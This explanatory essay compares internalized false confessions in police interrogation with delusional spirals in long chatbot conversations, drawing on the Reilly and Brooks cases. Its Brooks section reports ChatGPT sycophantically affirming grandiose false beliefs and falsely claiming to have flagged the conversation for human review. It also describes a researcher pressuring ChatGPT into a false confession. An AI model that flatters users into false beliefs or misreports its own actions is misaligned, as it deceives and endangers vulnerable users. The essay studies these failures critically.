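# False confessions and long chatbot conversations: how prolonged dialogue can change belief

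## What false confessions are, and why they are compared with chatbot conversations

A false confession is an admission of guilt by someone who did not commit the crime. Many people who make one know it is untrue and confess to end the questioning. But after hours with the police, an ordinary person may come to believe he committed the crime, and may even begin to remember doing it, as 18-year-old Peter Reilly did in 1973 after finding his mother dead. This is puzzling because people would seem to know better than anyone else what they have recently done.

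Some users of AI chatbots have reportedly come out of very long conversations convinced that the software is conscious, that they have made a great discovery in physics, or that they have a prophet's mission. As with false confessions, a long exchange with one confident partner ends in a false belief. Psychologists have studied false confessions since the 1980s and have some idea which features of police questioning cause them. It is much less clear whether the same features matter in chatbot conversations, and the two settings differ in ways that could make the similarity superficial.

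### Three types of false confession

In 1985, the psychologists Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman divided false confessions into voluntary, compliant and internalized ones, which is now the usual classification. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (2025), a review of the field by Kassin, Cleary and five other specialists, still uses it.

In a voluntary false confession, an innocent person claims responsibility without any pressure from the police. For example, some 200 people confessed to the 1932 kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's infant son. The motive may be notoriety or self-punishment, but the most common motive is probably to protect the real offender. In a compliant false confession, an innocent person confesses to escape pressure or gain something, while knowing he is innocent. The gain can be as small as sleep, a phone call or permission to go home. In an internalized false confession,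 an innocent person comes to believe, at least for a time, that he did or may have done what the police accuse him of.

Only in internalized false confessions does questioning change what a person believes, which is the effect that matters for chatbots. Compliant confessors change what they say but not what they believe happened. A few voluntary confessors believe their story because they cannot tell fact from fantasy, but no questioner persuaded them of it. These differences are easy to miss because a signed statement looks the same whether or not the person believes it. Similarly, a chatbot user who types "fine, you're right" and moves on has complied, but the reply doesn't show whether they changed their mind.

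Most of the American cases arise from accusatory interrogation. Its best-known form is the Reid technique, which the polygraph examiner John E. Reid developed with Fred Inbau in the 1940s. The investigator first interviews the suspect and judges from his answers and demeanor whether he is lying. People in general judge this correctly only about 54% of the time, and training does not reliably improve their accuracy. If the investigator decides that the suspect is lying, a nine-step interrogation follows in a small private room. The investigator begins by flatly asserting that the suspect is guilty, then cuts off denials and presents evidence, which may lawfully be invented in the United States (a false evidence ploy). The investigator also offers sympathy and moral excuses that make the consequences of confessing seem milder (minimization). The suspect is then asked to choose between two versions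 of the crime, one monstrous and one understandable, both of which assume guilt. Once he accepts either version, the investigator develops the admission into a full narrative. Since the 1990s, police in England and Wales have moved to a method called PEACE, which aims to gather information rather than obtain a confession, and several other countries have adopted variants of it.

### How often it happens

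The most reliable figures come from registries of exonerations, which are convictions that a court or other authority overturned because the person was innocent. According to Kassin and colleagues, a false confession by the exonerated person or a codefendant contributed to nearly 30% of the American convictions that DNA testing overturned. In the National Registry of Exonerations, which covers American exonerations of every kind since 1989, 13% of the more than 3,600 exonerated people had themselves confessed. The share is higher in Europe, where *European exonerations* (Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers, 2026) counts false confessions in 51 of 144 cases, or 35.4%.

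That European figure may be too high. Schneider and her coauthors point out that the registry's founders all specialize in false confessions, so they may have been more likely to hear of such cases than of others. More than half of the registry's cases also involve murder, manslaughter or attempts at either, and false confessions are more common in homicide cases in the American data too.

These percentages are shares of known errors, so they don't measure how often innocent suspects confess. Registries leave out people whose innocence comes to light before trial, and usually those who plead guilty to a lesser charge or confess to a shop's security staff. Other people remain in prison with false confessions that nobody has managed to disprove. In 1998 the legal scholar Paul Cassell estimated that about one in every 30,000 convictions was a wrongful conviction resulting from a false confession.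 The researchers Richard Leo and Richard Ofshe replied that no such calculation was feasible, because police did not record interrogations and nobody kept the necessary statistics. The registry totals also combine compliant and internalized confessions, so the frequency of internalized confessions, the type that involves belief, is even more uncertain.

### What each kind of evidence can show

In *False Confessions*, Farrugia (2025) surveyed the literature and found 230 studies: 130 experiments, 89 surveys and only 11 analyses of real cases or interrogations. The balance matters because researchers use these methods to answer different questions.

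Archives of proven cases show that false confessions happen when the stakes are real, and which circumstances recur. The most cited archive, by Steven Drizin and Richard Leo, holds 125 American cases from 1971 to 2002. These archives have no comparison group. If most of the people in one faced long questioning, that suggests long questioning may contribute to false confessions, but we would also want to know how many innocent people faced long questioning and did not confess.

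Surveys can include cases that no court examined, but they rely on people telling the truth. In one survey of Scottish prisoners, a third said they had falsely confessed to the police at least once, and more than 62% of those said their main reason was to cover for someone else. Field studies, in which researchers watch live or recorded interrogations and code what happens, show well what the police do and for how long. But the researchers seldom know for certain who is guilty, so they can rarely tell a false confession from a true one.

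Experiments solve both problems. The researcher knows who did what and can assign people to treatments at random, so a difference in the outcome can be attributed to the treatment. Most experiments use one of two designs.

In the computer-crash task, the experimenter warns a participant who is about to type letters not to press a certain key, because it will crash the computer. The computer is set up to crash anyway, and the experimenter then accuses the innocent participant of pressing the key and asks for a signed confession. In the original version, Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, varied the pace of the typing, which affects how sure people can be of which keys they pressed. They also varied whether a confederate, someone secretly working with the experimenter, claimed to have seen the participant press the key. They measured separately whether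 participants signed, whether they came to believe they were guilty, and whether they confabulated, meaning they filled the gap in memory with imagined details they took to be real.

In the cheating task, which Melissa Russano and colleagues introduced in 2005, participants work on problems and are forbidden to help one another on some of them. A confederate draws some participants into breaking the rule and leaves the others alone. The experimenter then accuses both groups of cheating and presses them to sign a confession, using sympathy, a promise of leniency, both or neither. Because some participants are guilty and others innocent, the task can show whether a tactic increases false confessions more than true ones. It is less useful for studying whether innocent people come to believe they are guilty. Helping a stranger solve a problem is harder to do without noticing than brushing a key,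 so an innocent participant who signs is probably just complying.

### The dispute over laboratory evidence

Critics say that neither task resembles a murder inquiry. In *False Confessions* (2024), a review with the same short title as Farrugia's, Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski examined the 29 studies behind a recent meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of results). They found that 23 used students as participants and none used real suspects, real investigators or real crimes. In another experiment, participants who convinced the interrogator of their innocence were rewarded with an extra movie ticket. A murder suspect has the strongest possible reasons not to confess, they argue, and no laboratory recreates an interrogator's attempt to overcome those reasons. They also criticize the archives, saying that Drizin and Leo mixed false confessions with false guilty pleas and lesser admissions.

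The article was published in *Behavioral Sciences & the Law*, and its authors declare no conflicts of interest. But the Reid firm, an interested party because it sells the training the article defends, offers a copy on its website. On the other side, Kassin and several of his coauthors are defending a literature they largely built.

Kassin and colleagues reply that the evidence comes from case archives, observation of real interrogations and surveys as well as experiments. Although these methods have different weaknesses, Kassin and colleagues argue that the results support the same conclusion: tactics that recur in proven false confessions also raise the rate of false confession when experimenters vary them. They add that some 20 meta-analyses support the findings, and that at least 80% of 87 experts in a survey considered them reliable enough to present in court. Welner and colleagues fairly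 object that the survey left out the police and the clinicians who assess suspects, but this objection does not apply to the experiments.

The critics are right that the percentage of students who sign a form should not be read as the percentage of innocent murder suspects who would confess, but the direction of an effect is harder to dismiss. Welner and colleagues point instead to a survey of 249 inmates, in which the length of the interrogation was not associated with making a full confession. But that survey counted confessions of every kind, most of them presumably true, so it is weak evidence about innocent people. The critics also accept that internalized confessions occur. In their account, the suspect distrusts his own memory, thinks he is helping the investigation, and feels persuaded rather than coerced.

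The low stakes of the laboratory may be an advantage when comparing false confessions with chatbot conversations. A chatbot user does not face prison for agreeing, and in that respect is more like a student at a crashed computer than a murder suspect. However, the student's session is far shorter than the chatbot conversations of interest.

### How chatbots use context, and what a delusional spiral is

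A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then tune it, partly on people's ratings of its answers. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) describe what goes into each reply: the user's latest message, standing instructions from the developer, and the context, which here means the earlier conversation and sometimes stored notes about the user. If a user writes that his coworkers are plotting against him and the chatbot replies as if the plot were real, both messages become input for the next reply. People tend to rate agreement highly, so the tuning can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Dohnány and colleagues propose that sycophancy and the reuse of earlier messages can together form a loop in which user and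 chatbot each strengthen the other's version of a false belief. They call many aspects of the proposal speculative.

A delusional spiral is a long chatbot conversation in which a user's false belief grows stronger and more elaborate as the chatbot affirms it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of such conversations, covering 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people. The team used a language model to label the messages, checked a sample by hand, and found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. Many of the 19 came from a support group for people harmed by chatbot use, and the team excluded logs without evidence of delusions. The logs can therefore show what a spiral looks like, but not how common spirals are or whether the same people would have become deluded without the chatbot.

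News reports often call these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a recognized diagnosis, as an article from McGill University points out. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganized thought, but a person can have a delusion without the other symptoms. Moore and colleagues therefore prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom without specifying a diagnosis. A clinical review, *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026), treats AI-induced psychosis as a proposed construct. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a commentary, notes that patients in earlier decades believed that the radio or television was sending them personal messages. Unlike a radio or television, however, a chatbot replies to the user, and a fluent reply can seem to have an intention behind it.

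Chatbot conversations differ from interrogations in at least two ways. First, an interrogator starts with a fixed theory and pushes the suspect toward it, whereas a chatbot tends to follow the user, who often supplies the first version of the false idea. Second, the suspect's false belief is about a past act of his own, usually a shameful one, while users in spirals mostly come to believe things about the world, the chatbot or their own importance, many of them flattering.

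### Three questions for the comparison

A general resemblance settles very little, so it makes sense to take the features of interrogation one at a time (its length, for instance, or the questioner's certainty) and ask the same things of each:

1. Does the feature make people more likely to accept a false account, according to research on interrogation?
2. Do chatbot conversations have the feature, or something that works in the same way?
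3. Has anyone shown that it changes what chatbot users believe?

Even if the answers to the first two questions are yes, the answer to the third could be no. Logs and tests of chatbots can establish how chatbots behave. *DelusionEval* (2026), for example, presented current models with 677 conversation histories built from the transcripts of 18 users who reported spirals, and found that the models still behave in ways typical of such spirals. But a user could read the same replies without being affected, so this is evidence only about the chatbots.

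Evidence about users is scarcer. Researchers at Stanford University analyzed messages from 19 users and estimated that the chatbots' influence on the users lasted longer than the users' influence on the chatbots, but the users were not randomly assigned to their conversations. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports randomized experiments. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. These exchanges were short, averaging four or five participant messages, and the chatbot was instructed to persuade. Spirals, by contrast, are long, and the chatbot has no instructions to persuade the user.

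No published study appears to have tested the comparison with interrogation directly. Researchers could accuse participants of something they had not done, have either a chatbot or a human question them, vary one feature at a time, and then measure in private what the participants believed. In a much-reported demonstration of the reverse, described by The Intercept (2026), Paul Heaton, a criminal justice researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, used Reid tactics on ChatGPT until it endorsed a statement accepting that it had hacked his accounts, which it could not have done. Kassin found this worrying because stress and fatigue cannot wear software down. But a chatbot's replies depend on its context, and Heaton had filled the context with invented findings attributed to an OpenAI employee and then negotiated the wording. The episode shows how far a user can change what a chatbot writes,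 but it doesn't show whether a chatbot can change what a user believes.

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reports the closest experiment with human participants. The researchers questioned people as witnesses to a store robbery, some of them through an AI "police chatbot". The chatbot asked leading questions, such as where the robbers had left their car, when they had come on foot. If a participant went along with the false detail, the chatbot confirmed the answer and elaborated on it. The researchers tested participants' memories immediately and a week later. This resembles an interrogator feeding details to a suspect, but the participants were recalling what other people had done, and nobody accused them of anything.

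## How a person comes to accept a false account, step by step

The participants who talked to the AI "police chatbot" were mistaken about what some robbers had done. An innocent suspect who comes to accept a false account has to give up his knowledge of what he himself did last night, which seems much more secure. Psychologists who have studied such cases think this happens gradually, and that he loses confidence in his memory before he starts to believe he is guilty.

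### Memory distrust

In the early 1980s, the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson and his colleague James MacKeith introduced the term "memory distrust syndrome" for this loss of confidence. Gudjonsson (2021), in *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions*, defines it as a profound distrust of one's own recollections, which makes a person especially likely to rely on outside cues and suggestions. A suspect may remember the evening accurately and still decide that he can't rely on his memory. Some people distrust their memories more than others in everyday life, but in the confession cases the questioning seems to have caused the distrust or made it much worse.

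An innocent person can normally reject a false accusation of murder by reasoning that he would remember killing someone, and he has no such memory. Daniel Schacter, a memory researcher at Harvard, calls the rule behind this reasoning the distinctiveness heuristic. People expect to recall distinctive details of an experience before they will say they remember it.

The rule shows up in simple memory tests as well as in murder inquiries. Dodson and Schacter (2002), in *When False Recognition Meets Metacognition*, had people study words, pictures or both, and then gave them a recognition test in which the new words appeared twice. Repetition makes a word feel familiar, so people may wrongly think they studied it. Those who had studied pictures made this mistake less often than those who had studied only words. Apparently, they expected to remember a picture, so they rejected a familiar word when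 no picture came to mind.

How strongly a missing memory suggests innocence depends on how likely one thinks a guilty person is to forget. Suppose a suspect assumes that only one killer in a thousand would have no memory of the killing. An innocent person is certain to have none, so the suspect's lack of memory divides the odds of his guilt by a thousand, and the police would need extraordinary evidence to make up for it. If they persuade him that half of all killers block out the memory, his lack of memory only halves the odds. The numbers are invented and suspects presumably don't do this arithmetic, but it explains why an interrogator only has to give a suspect a reason why his memory of the crime might be missing, and doesn't have to contradict what he remembers.

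Schacter mentions two such reasons, that the person was intoxicated or could have repressed something horrendous, and both turn up in real cases. Stephen Miller, one of three men wrongly convicted of a murder in Cardiff, heard the police dispute his account more than 300 times over 19 interview tapes. On the seventh tape he was still angrily denying involvement, but he began to accept that he had been "stoned" that night, that the drugs had affected his memory, and that he could possibly have been at the scene. In Nebraska, as Kassin and colleagues recount, a police psychologist suggested to suspects in a murder case that they had repressed their memories of the crime. Four of them confessed, and DNA evidence cleared them 20 years later.

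### The five stages

In *The Role of Memory Distrust in Cases of Internalised False Confession* (2014), Gudjonsson and four colleagues arranged these observations into a sequence of five stages: trigger, plausibility, acceptance, memory reconstruction and resolution. They call the sequence a heuristic model, meaning an aid to understanding cases.

The trigger may be an arrest, a conversation with the police, leading questions or a direct attack on the suspect's memory. At this point he still knows, or would say, that he is innocent, but he starts to wonder whether his memory is good enough to settle the matter.

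Once the suspect is confused, the questioner can give him a story in which he committed the crime and a reason for having forgotten it. He still doesn't remember the crime, but he comes to believe he could have committed it. This step, plausibility, takes more persuasion when the alleged offense is more serious. For example, a typist will admit that he may have hit the wrong key far more readily than a son will admit that he may have killed his mother.

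At both the plausibility and acceptance stages, the suspect says something like "maybe I did," but by acceptance he has abandoned his own belief or memory of innocence. The distinctiveness heuristic no longer protects him. He relies only on what the questioner tells him, and concludes from it that he probably did it.

A person who thinks he committed a murder but can't remember it tries to work out what must have happened, often using details from the police or a visit to the crime scene. During this memory reconstruction he may confabulate, or mistake imagined events for real ones. The neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman distinguished two forms of confabulation. Spontaneous confabulation is rare and can result from brain disease. Provoked confabulation is a fairly common and usually temporary extension of normal remembering, which occurs when a memory is weak and someone presses for an answer.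 Kopelman considers confabulation central to internalized confessions. If these confessions mostly involve the provoked form, as Gudjonsson's cases suggest, a suspect doesn't need to be mentally ill to produce a detailed false memory.

Resolution comes when the questioning stops and the confusion clears. The suspect relies on his own memory again and usually retracts the confession, in most cases within hours.

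The model rests largely on two Icelandic investigations from the 1970s into the disappearance of two men. Courts convicted six people without a body, forensic evidence or a credible witness, and five of the six profoundly distrusted their own memories. These were extreme cases, with solitary confinement of up to 741 days. Gudjonsson was also personally involved. He met five of the six in 1976 as a young detective in Reykjavik, and he later advised an official review of the convictions. Iceland's Supreme Court overturned the five men's convictions in 2018, but the one woman's conviction for perjury remained.

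A more general weakness is that researchers fitted the stages to people already known to have confessed falsely. This leaves out suspects who began to doubt their memories and decided they might have committed the crime, but went no further. In experiments such as the computer-crash task, some innocent participants come to believe the accusation, and some of those invent details. These results support parts of the sequence, but they don't show that everyone takes the steps in this order.

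### Peter Reilly's interrogation

On the evening of September 28, 1973, Peter Reilly drove a friend home from a meeting at a teen center in Canaan, Connecticut. By his own account, he then went home and found his mother, Barbara Gibbons, on her bedroom floor, covered in blood and struggling to breathe. He made several calls for help, and a state trooper arrived at 10:02 p.m. The police strip-searched him and found no blood on his body or clothes.

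The trial judge's opinion in *Reilly v. State* (Speziale, 1976) gives the timetable of what followed. A police lieutenant questioned Reilly from about 6 to 8 the next morning. Officers then took him to Hartford for a polygraph test he had requested, and the test and further questioning there took more than six hours. Together, these sessions agree with the eight hours of questioning given in *Peter A. Reilly Trial*, an encyclopedia article. *Time* reported 25 nearly sleepless hours of questioning and testing, which presumably includes his time waiting in custody.

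Reilly knew at the start that he had come home and found his mother dying, and he presumably expected the polygraph to confirm it. Instead the police told him that he had failed and that the test could not be wrong. According to Kassin and colleagues, he answered, "This test is giving me doubts right now." At this point, which Gudjonsson calls the trigger, Reilly has begun to doubt his own mind about the night before because the test contradicts it, but he hasn't admitted anything or reported any memory.

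Hours later Reilly said, "Well, it really looks like I did it." People who remember doing something don't normally say that it looks as if they did it. Reilly was drawing a conclusion about himself from evidence that other people had given him. By then he had moved past plausibility and was at or near acceptance. It is harder to tell why he found it plausible that he had forgotten. The judge's opinion doesn't mention drink or drugs, so repression seems the more likely of Schacter's two explanations.

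The Lakeville Journal reports that Reilly also says on the police tapes, "I definitely did do what happened to my mother last night." He sounds certain, but he describes nothing that he saw or felt, and he refers to the crime only as something that "happened" to her. He described slashing her throat with a razor only later in the interrogation, in what Kassin and colleagues call a vivid false memory. His belief therefore came before the memory, as the model predicts.

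All of this depends on what he said, and an exhausted 18-year-old who only wanted to stop might have said some of the same things. *Time* described him as anxious to please authority and wrote that he agreed "almost obligingly" with the police. Some of what he said was probably compliance. But the remark about the polygraph concedes too little to be an obvious attempt to please someone, and it reads much more like thinking aloud.

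A jury convicted Reilly of manslaughter in April 1974, after more than 15 hours of deliberation, and he was sentenced to six to sixteen years. Two years later Speziale, the trial judge, ordered a new trial. A neighbor had been watching a film on television when Reilly called her to ask for an ambulance, and a CBS executive testified that the scene she remembered could not have aired before 9:50:10 p.m. That would have left Reilly very little time to kill his mother, wash, change and hide his clothes before the trooper arrived. The police had also matched a fingerprint on the back door to another man. The state never tried Reilly again.

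Speziale found no impropriety in how the police had obtained the confession, but he thought it unjust that the jury had heard no expert explain it. At the hearing for the new trial, a psychiatrist, Herbert Spiegel, testified that Reilly had difficulty telling a statement from a question when dealing with people in authority, and that he "can easily accept as a fact something that he knows nothing about." Spiegel based this on a new test he had helped develop, and he examined Reilly only afterward, so his testimony is weaker evidence of Reilly's state of mind during the interrogation than the recordings are.

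### Agreeing, believing and remembering

Reilly seems to have agreed aloud, then believed, and then remembered. Many people agree without ever believing, and many come to believe without remembering anything. Michael Crowe was 14 when police in California questioned him about the stabbing of his sister and confronted him with false evidence. He came to believe he had done it but knew he had no memory of it, and told them, "I'm not sure how I did it. All I know is I did it." One of the six people convicted in Iceland, a former teacher named Gudjón Skarphedinsson, also came to believe that he had taken part in a killing, although he never had any memory of it independent of what the investigators told him.

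People can also form a false memory without being accused of anything. In one of the Icelandic cases, a prosecution witness began to "remember" being at the scene of the killing after two days of leading questions in court and five hours of confrontation with a defendant. The police had already taken him to see the apartment. Another witness withdrew his statement after ten months, when he realized he had never seen the events he described. The process therefore does not require guilt or fear of punishment, which matters for a comparison with chatbot users, who usually have neither.

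Richard Ofshe and Richard Leo object to the word "internalized" because it makes the change sound deeper than it is. They prefer "persuaded" false confession, and argue that ordinary police questioning produces a belief that is unstable and adapted to the situation. Gudjonsson largely agrees, although he thinks they underestimate what extreme methods like the Icelandic ones can do. He writes that in most cases the suspects never fully believed they were guilty. They accepted that they may have done it, or probably had, which he regards as a change of belief more than a stable false memory. Reilly's case, with its detail of the razor, is thus an unusually complete example.

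The distinction between believing and remembering can also change the result of an experiment. In a 2015 study, Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter tried to give university students a false memory of committing a crime in early adolescence. With the students' permission, they first asked the students' caregivers for true events from those years. An interviewer then talked to each student three times about one true event and one invented one. For some students, the invented event was a theft or an assault that had brought them into contact with the police.

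In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Can Be Convinced They Committed a Crime That Never Happened*, Shaw says that creating a false memory takes only three hours of friendly interviewing in which the interviewer introduces a few wrong details and uses poor memory-retrieval techniques. The interviewer in her study with Porter didn't accuse or threaten anyone, but the two researchers classified 70% of the students in the crime group as having false memories. The students described these in as much detail, including sights and sounds, as they described real events.

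Other memory researchers thought the figure far too high. Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2018), in *Deconstructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, recoded the same data using criteria that separate false memories from false beliefs. Under these criteria, a student who accepts that the event happened and speculates about how it might have gone does not count as remembering it. The rate of false memories fell to 26–30%, about what similar earlier experiments had found. Shaw has defended the original criteria. The 2015 paper also contained some calculation errors, which she attributed to rounding and missing spreadsheet cells. The British Psychological Society reports that these errors do not change the main findings.

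Methodologists think the stricter coding is better for studying memory, but the lower figure doesn't mean that the other students were unaffected. Many of the students Wade and colleagues excluded from the count had apparently still come to believe that they had committed a crime. That belief is enough to make a suspect confess. The finding also suggests that friendly, suggestive conversation changes beliefs more easily than it creates memories.

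It is hard to tell from the outside whether someone believes a false account. A student who tells a pleasant interviewer "I suppose I must have" may only be going along with her, and a person who agrees with a chatbot in a chat log may be doing the same. The best evidence is often what people do after the conversation ends, or what they do against their own interests while it is going on.

### Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

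In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no history of mental illness, had a conversation with ChatGPT that ran to more than a million words and took about 300 hours over roughly three weeks. Kashmir Hill of the New York Times profiled him. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, later analyzed the transcripts with Brooks's permission.

According to a case summary by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, Brooks was using ChatGPT to discuss thought experiments when he came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that would change the world. Adler (2025) writes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that ChatGPT then built up the ideas that Brooks had found critical vulnerabilities in the internet, that the fate of the world was in his hands, and that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not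 die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to report the vulnerabilities to the National Security Agency.

The model's first stage fits Brooks's case badly. Nobody arrested him or told him that his memory was faulty, and he began the conversation himself, out of curiosity. A trigger in Gudjonsson's sense makes a person doubt himself. The first time ChatGPT praised Brooks's idea as important could perhaps count as a trigger, but praise would tend to make him more confident.

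Plausibility fits much better. Brooks had no scientific reputation, so he had good reason to doubt that he had made a historic discovery, and he did doubt it. "You're not just hyping me up, right," he asked at one point. ChatGPT assured him more than fifty times that the discovery was real. The conversation gave him the reason he needed to think that somebody like him could have found what the experts had missed, just as an interrogation can give a murder suspect the reason he needs to think that he could have forgotten the crime.

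He also reached acceptance. According to Fortune (2025), he spiraled into paranoia, and he spent 300 hours in three weeks talking to the chatbot, which is hard to explain as mere politeness. But he asked for reassurance fifty times, so he was not entirely sure. He may have been like Gudjonsson's suspects, who thought the accusation was probably true and kept looking for something to settle it.

Memory reconstruction has no real counterpart in Brooks's case. He had no missing event to recover, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that he misremembered his own past. The energy shield and the messages from the future added detail to a theory, as the razor did to Reilly's supposed guilt. But Reilly believed he had experienced the detail about the razor, whereas Brooks was drawing conclusions about the world. The idea about Brooks's future self comes closest to the interrogation cases,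 because it at least concerned his own life.

According to the New York Times, another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks break free of the false belief. Gemini had taken no part in the three weeks of conversation, so its context contained none of the earlier affirmation except what Brooks chose to tell it. This step corresponds roughly to resolution, when a suspect gets away from his questioner and recovers his own view of things, although Brooks, unlike the suspect, had been free to leave all along.

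Brooks then tried to report what had happened. ChatGPT said it would "escalate this conversation internally" for review by OpenAI. Brooks was skeptical and asked if this was true, and ChatGPT assured him that it had flagged the conversation manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it told him that it had submitted multiple critical flags and that the conversation was awaiting human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can do none of this. When Brooks wrote directly to the company's support team, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and the next was a general message about chatbots' mistakes.

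By the time of this last exchange, Brooks had rejected the discovery and knew that ChatGPT had misled him for weeks. Yet he again put his doubts to ChatGPT, and he came back later for news. He may only have been testing it, or he may have stopped believing the story while still partly treating the chatbot as a source of facts.

### Trust in memory or trust in judgment

Brooks doesn't seem to have had memory distrust, if that means doubting one's own recollections. His error was one of judgment. He may have trusted his own judgment too much after hearing so often that he was exceptional, as the grandiose parts of the story suggest. Or he may have trusted it too little, since he could not check the mathematics himself and left the verdict to ChatGPT, as his fifty requests for reassurance suggest. Both could be true if he came to think highly of his ideas because he deferred to the chatbot's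 opinion of them.

The second description makes Brooks more like Reilly. An answer is good evidence only if it would have been different had the facts been different. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user would probably have called the discovery real whether it was or not, so each assurance was very weak evidence, and fifty from the same chatbot were hardly stronger than one. Brooks treated them as good evidence. The suspect makes the opposite mistake about his memory when the police persuade him that having no memory of the crime is not evidence of innocence. But he then also makes Brooks's mistake, because he gives great weight to claims his questioners would make whether or not he was guilty. Spiegel's testimony bore on this second mistake, since it was about Reilly's readiness to accept facts from people in authority and had little to do with his memory.

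It is uncertain why people would give a chatbot that kind of trust. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist who worked on that summary of the Brooks case, suggests in Columbia Magazine that people trust information from personal acquaintances more than information from other sources, and that they extend this trust to chatbots because talking to one feels like talking to a person. This is a reasonable hypothesis, though Brooks's case alone can't confirm it. Girgis and his colleagues also doubt that chatbot use by itself can cause psychosis, and suspect that the people in the reported cases were already close to serious mental illness. Brooks had no history of serious mental illness, but he could have had a vulnerability that nobody had noticed.

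Brooks told the New York Times that after he stopped believing, he worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder. In Gudjonsson's model, self-doubt comes first and makes a person more open to the false belief, but as far as the published accounts show, Brooks began to seriously doubt himself only after his belief had collapsed.

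## Time, isolation and lost sleep

Brooks talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours in three weeks. Police questioned Reilly for about eight hours during a night and a day when he had almost no sleep. Most interrogations and most chatbot conversations are short, and the ones that end in a false belief tend to be long. This doesn't show that length causes the belief, because someone's state of mind can prolong a conversation as well as result from it. Researchers have also tested length much less than they have tested particular police tactics.

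### How long interrogations last

Kassin and colleagues describe a survey of 631 North American investigators, who estimated that a typical interrogation lasts 1.60 hours and that the longest they had conducted averaged 4.21 hours. Suspects in a separate survey reported nearly the same typical length, 1.49 hours. English interviews are even shorter. Gudjonsson reports that he and a colleague examined 161 of them, and 95% lasted less than half an hour.

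Drizin and Leo compiled 125 proven false confessions from American cases. In the 44 cases where the length of questioning is known, it averaged 16.3 hours.

| Hours of questioning | Share of the 44 cases | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 | 16% | 7 |
| 6–12 | 34% | 15 |
| 12–24 | 39% | 17 |
| 24–48 | 7% | 3 |
| 48–72 | 2% | 1 |
| 72–96 | 2% | 1 |

A few extreme cases pull the average up, but the median is still 12 hours, more than seven times as long as the typical interrogation in the police survey.

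The two sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing. The archive's times run from start to finish, including breaks. Some come from newspapers, and defense lawyers sometimes count all of a suspect's time in custody. Four-fifths of the archive's cases are murders, and police presumably question murder suspects for longer than theft suspects. Gudjonsson reports an average of 2 hours and 16 minutes for 20 serious English cases in which the suspect first denied the crime and then confessed under coercive questioning. That is about six times the average for ordinary English interviews, and innocence was not one of his criteria for selecting the cases.

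A more basic problem is that a confession usually ends the questioning. An innocent man who holds out until midnight before confessing adds a much longer interrogation to the statistics than a guilty man who confesses after forty minutes. Heemskerk, Smalarz and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations*, point out that suspects tend to resist confrontational questioning more than friendly questioning, and that their resistance may lead the interrogator to press on. Length therefore partly reflects how hard the suspect resisted. The archive also has no comparison group, which makes the problem worse.

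Even if length does cause false confessions, it could do so in two ways. Suppose, for illustration, that an innocent suspect has a constant 3% chance of giving in during each hour of questioning. About 6% of such suspects will have confessed after two hours, and about 39% after 16 hours. Long interrogations would produce most of the false confessions even though the sixteenth hour was no more dangerous than the first. Alternatively, the chance might rise as the suspect tires. Researchers can't tell from the archive which explanation is right. If only total exposure matters, many short chatbot conversations could be as risky as a single long one, whereas if people wear down, a night's rest should help.

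Experiments could settle this, but few exist. Farrugia mapped 230 studies and counted only four instances in which researchers had related interrogation length to the rate of false confession, compared with 28 for interrogation tactics.

### What long questioning might do

The simplest explanation for a false confession is that the suspect wants the questioning to end. A denial brings more questioning immediately, while prison is far off and may seem unlikely to someone who knows he is innocent. People tend to give immediate relief too much weight. But this explains only why a suspect would say he did it, not why he would come to believe it, since he can get the same relief by lying.

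Isolation adds to the wish to escape. American interrogation manuals recommend a small, bare, soundproofed room, away from family and friends. People under stress look for company, which helps them. In one experiment that Kassin and colleagues cite, participants exposed to a physical stressor showed larger rises in blood pressure and cortisol, a stress hormone, when alone than when with a supportive companion.

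Being alone also means having nobody to check things with, which seems more relevant to belief. Detectives in Israel questioned Roman Zadorov, a Ukrainian immigrant suspected of murdering a girl, on and off for several days. They told him that they had found the victim's blood on his toolbox and clothing, and he answered that this was impossible. That night in jail he asked his cellmate, the only person he could consult, whether the police could make up evidence. The cellmate, an undercover detective, said they wouldn't. Zadorov couldn't remember the crime, became disoriented and confessed. An Israeli court has since overturned his conviction.

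Fatigue might affect both what a suspect says and what he believes. Krizan and Curran (2024), in *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, suggest that an exhausted suspect may confess just to get some rest, which would be a compliant confession. Severe sleep loss also impairs working memory, the sense of time and the ability to shift between ways of seeing a problem. An alibi depends on remembering when things happened and in what order, so a tired suspect may find it harder to defend his own account, even to himself. Krizan and Curran add that people who have lost sleep don't fully notice how impaired they are, and that nobody has established how much fatigue it takes to produce these effects.

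Heemskerk and colleagues tried to separate the effect of long questioning from the pressure of deciding whether to confess. They asked students 20 questions about past misdeeds. In the "interrogation" group, every denial led to 32 tedious follow-up questions, but students were told that frequent admissions would mean a later meeting with a police officer. Each student in a second group got the same follow-up questions as a partner in the first group, regardless of their own answers, so these students had the tedium without the dilemma. A third group had neither. Afterward, all the students worked on anagrams, not knowing that they were unsolvable. The researchers treated giving up early as a sign of depleted self-control.

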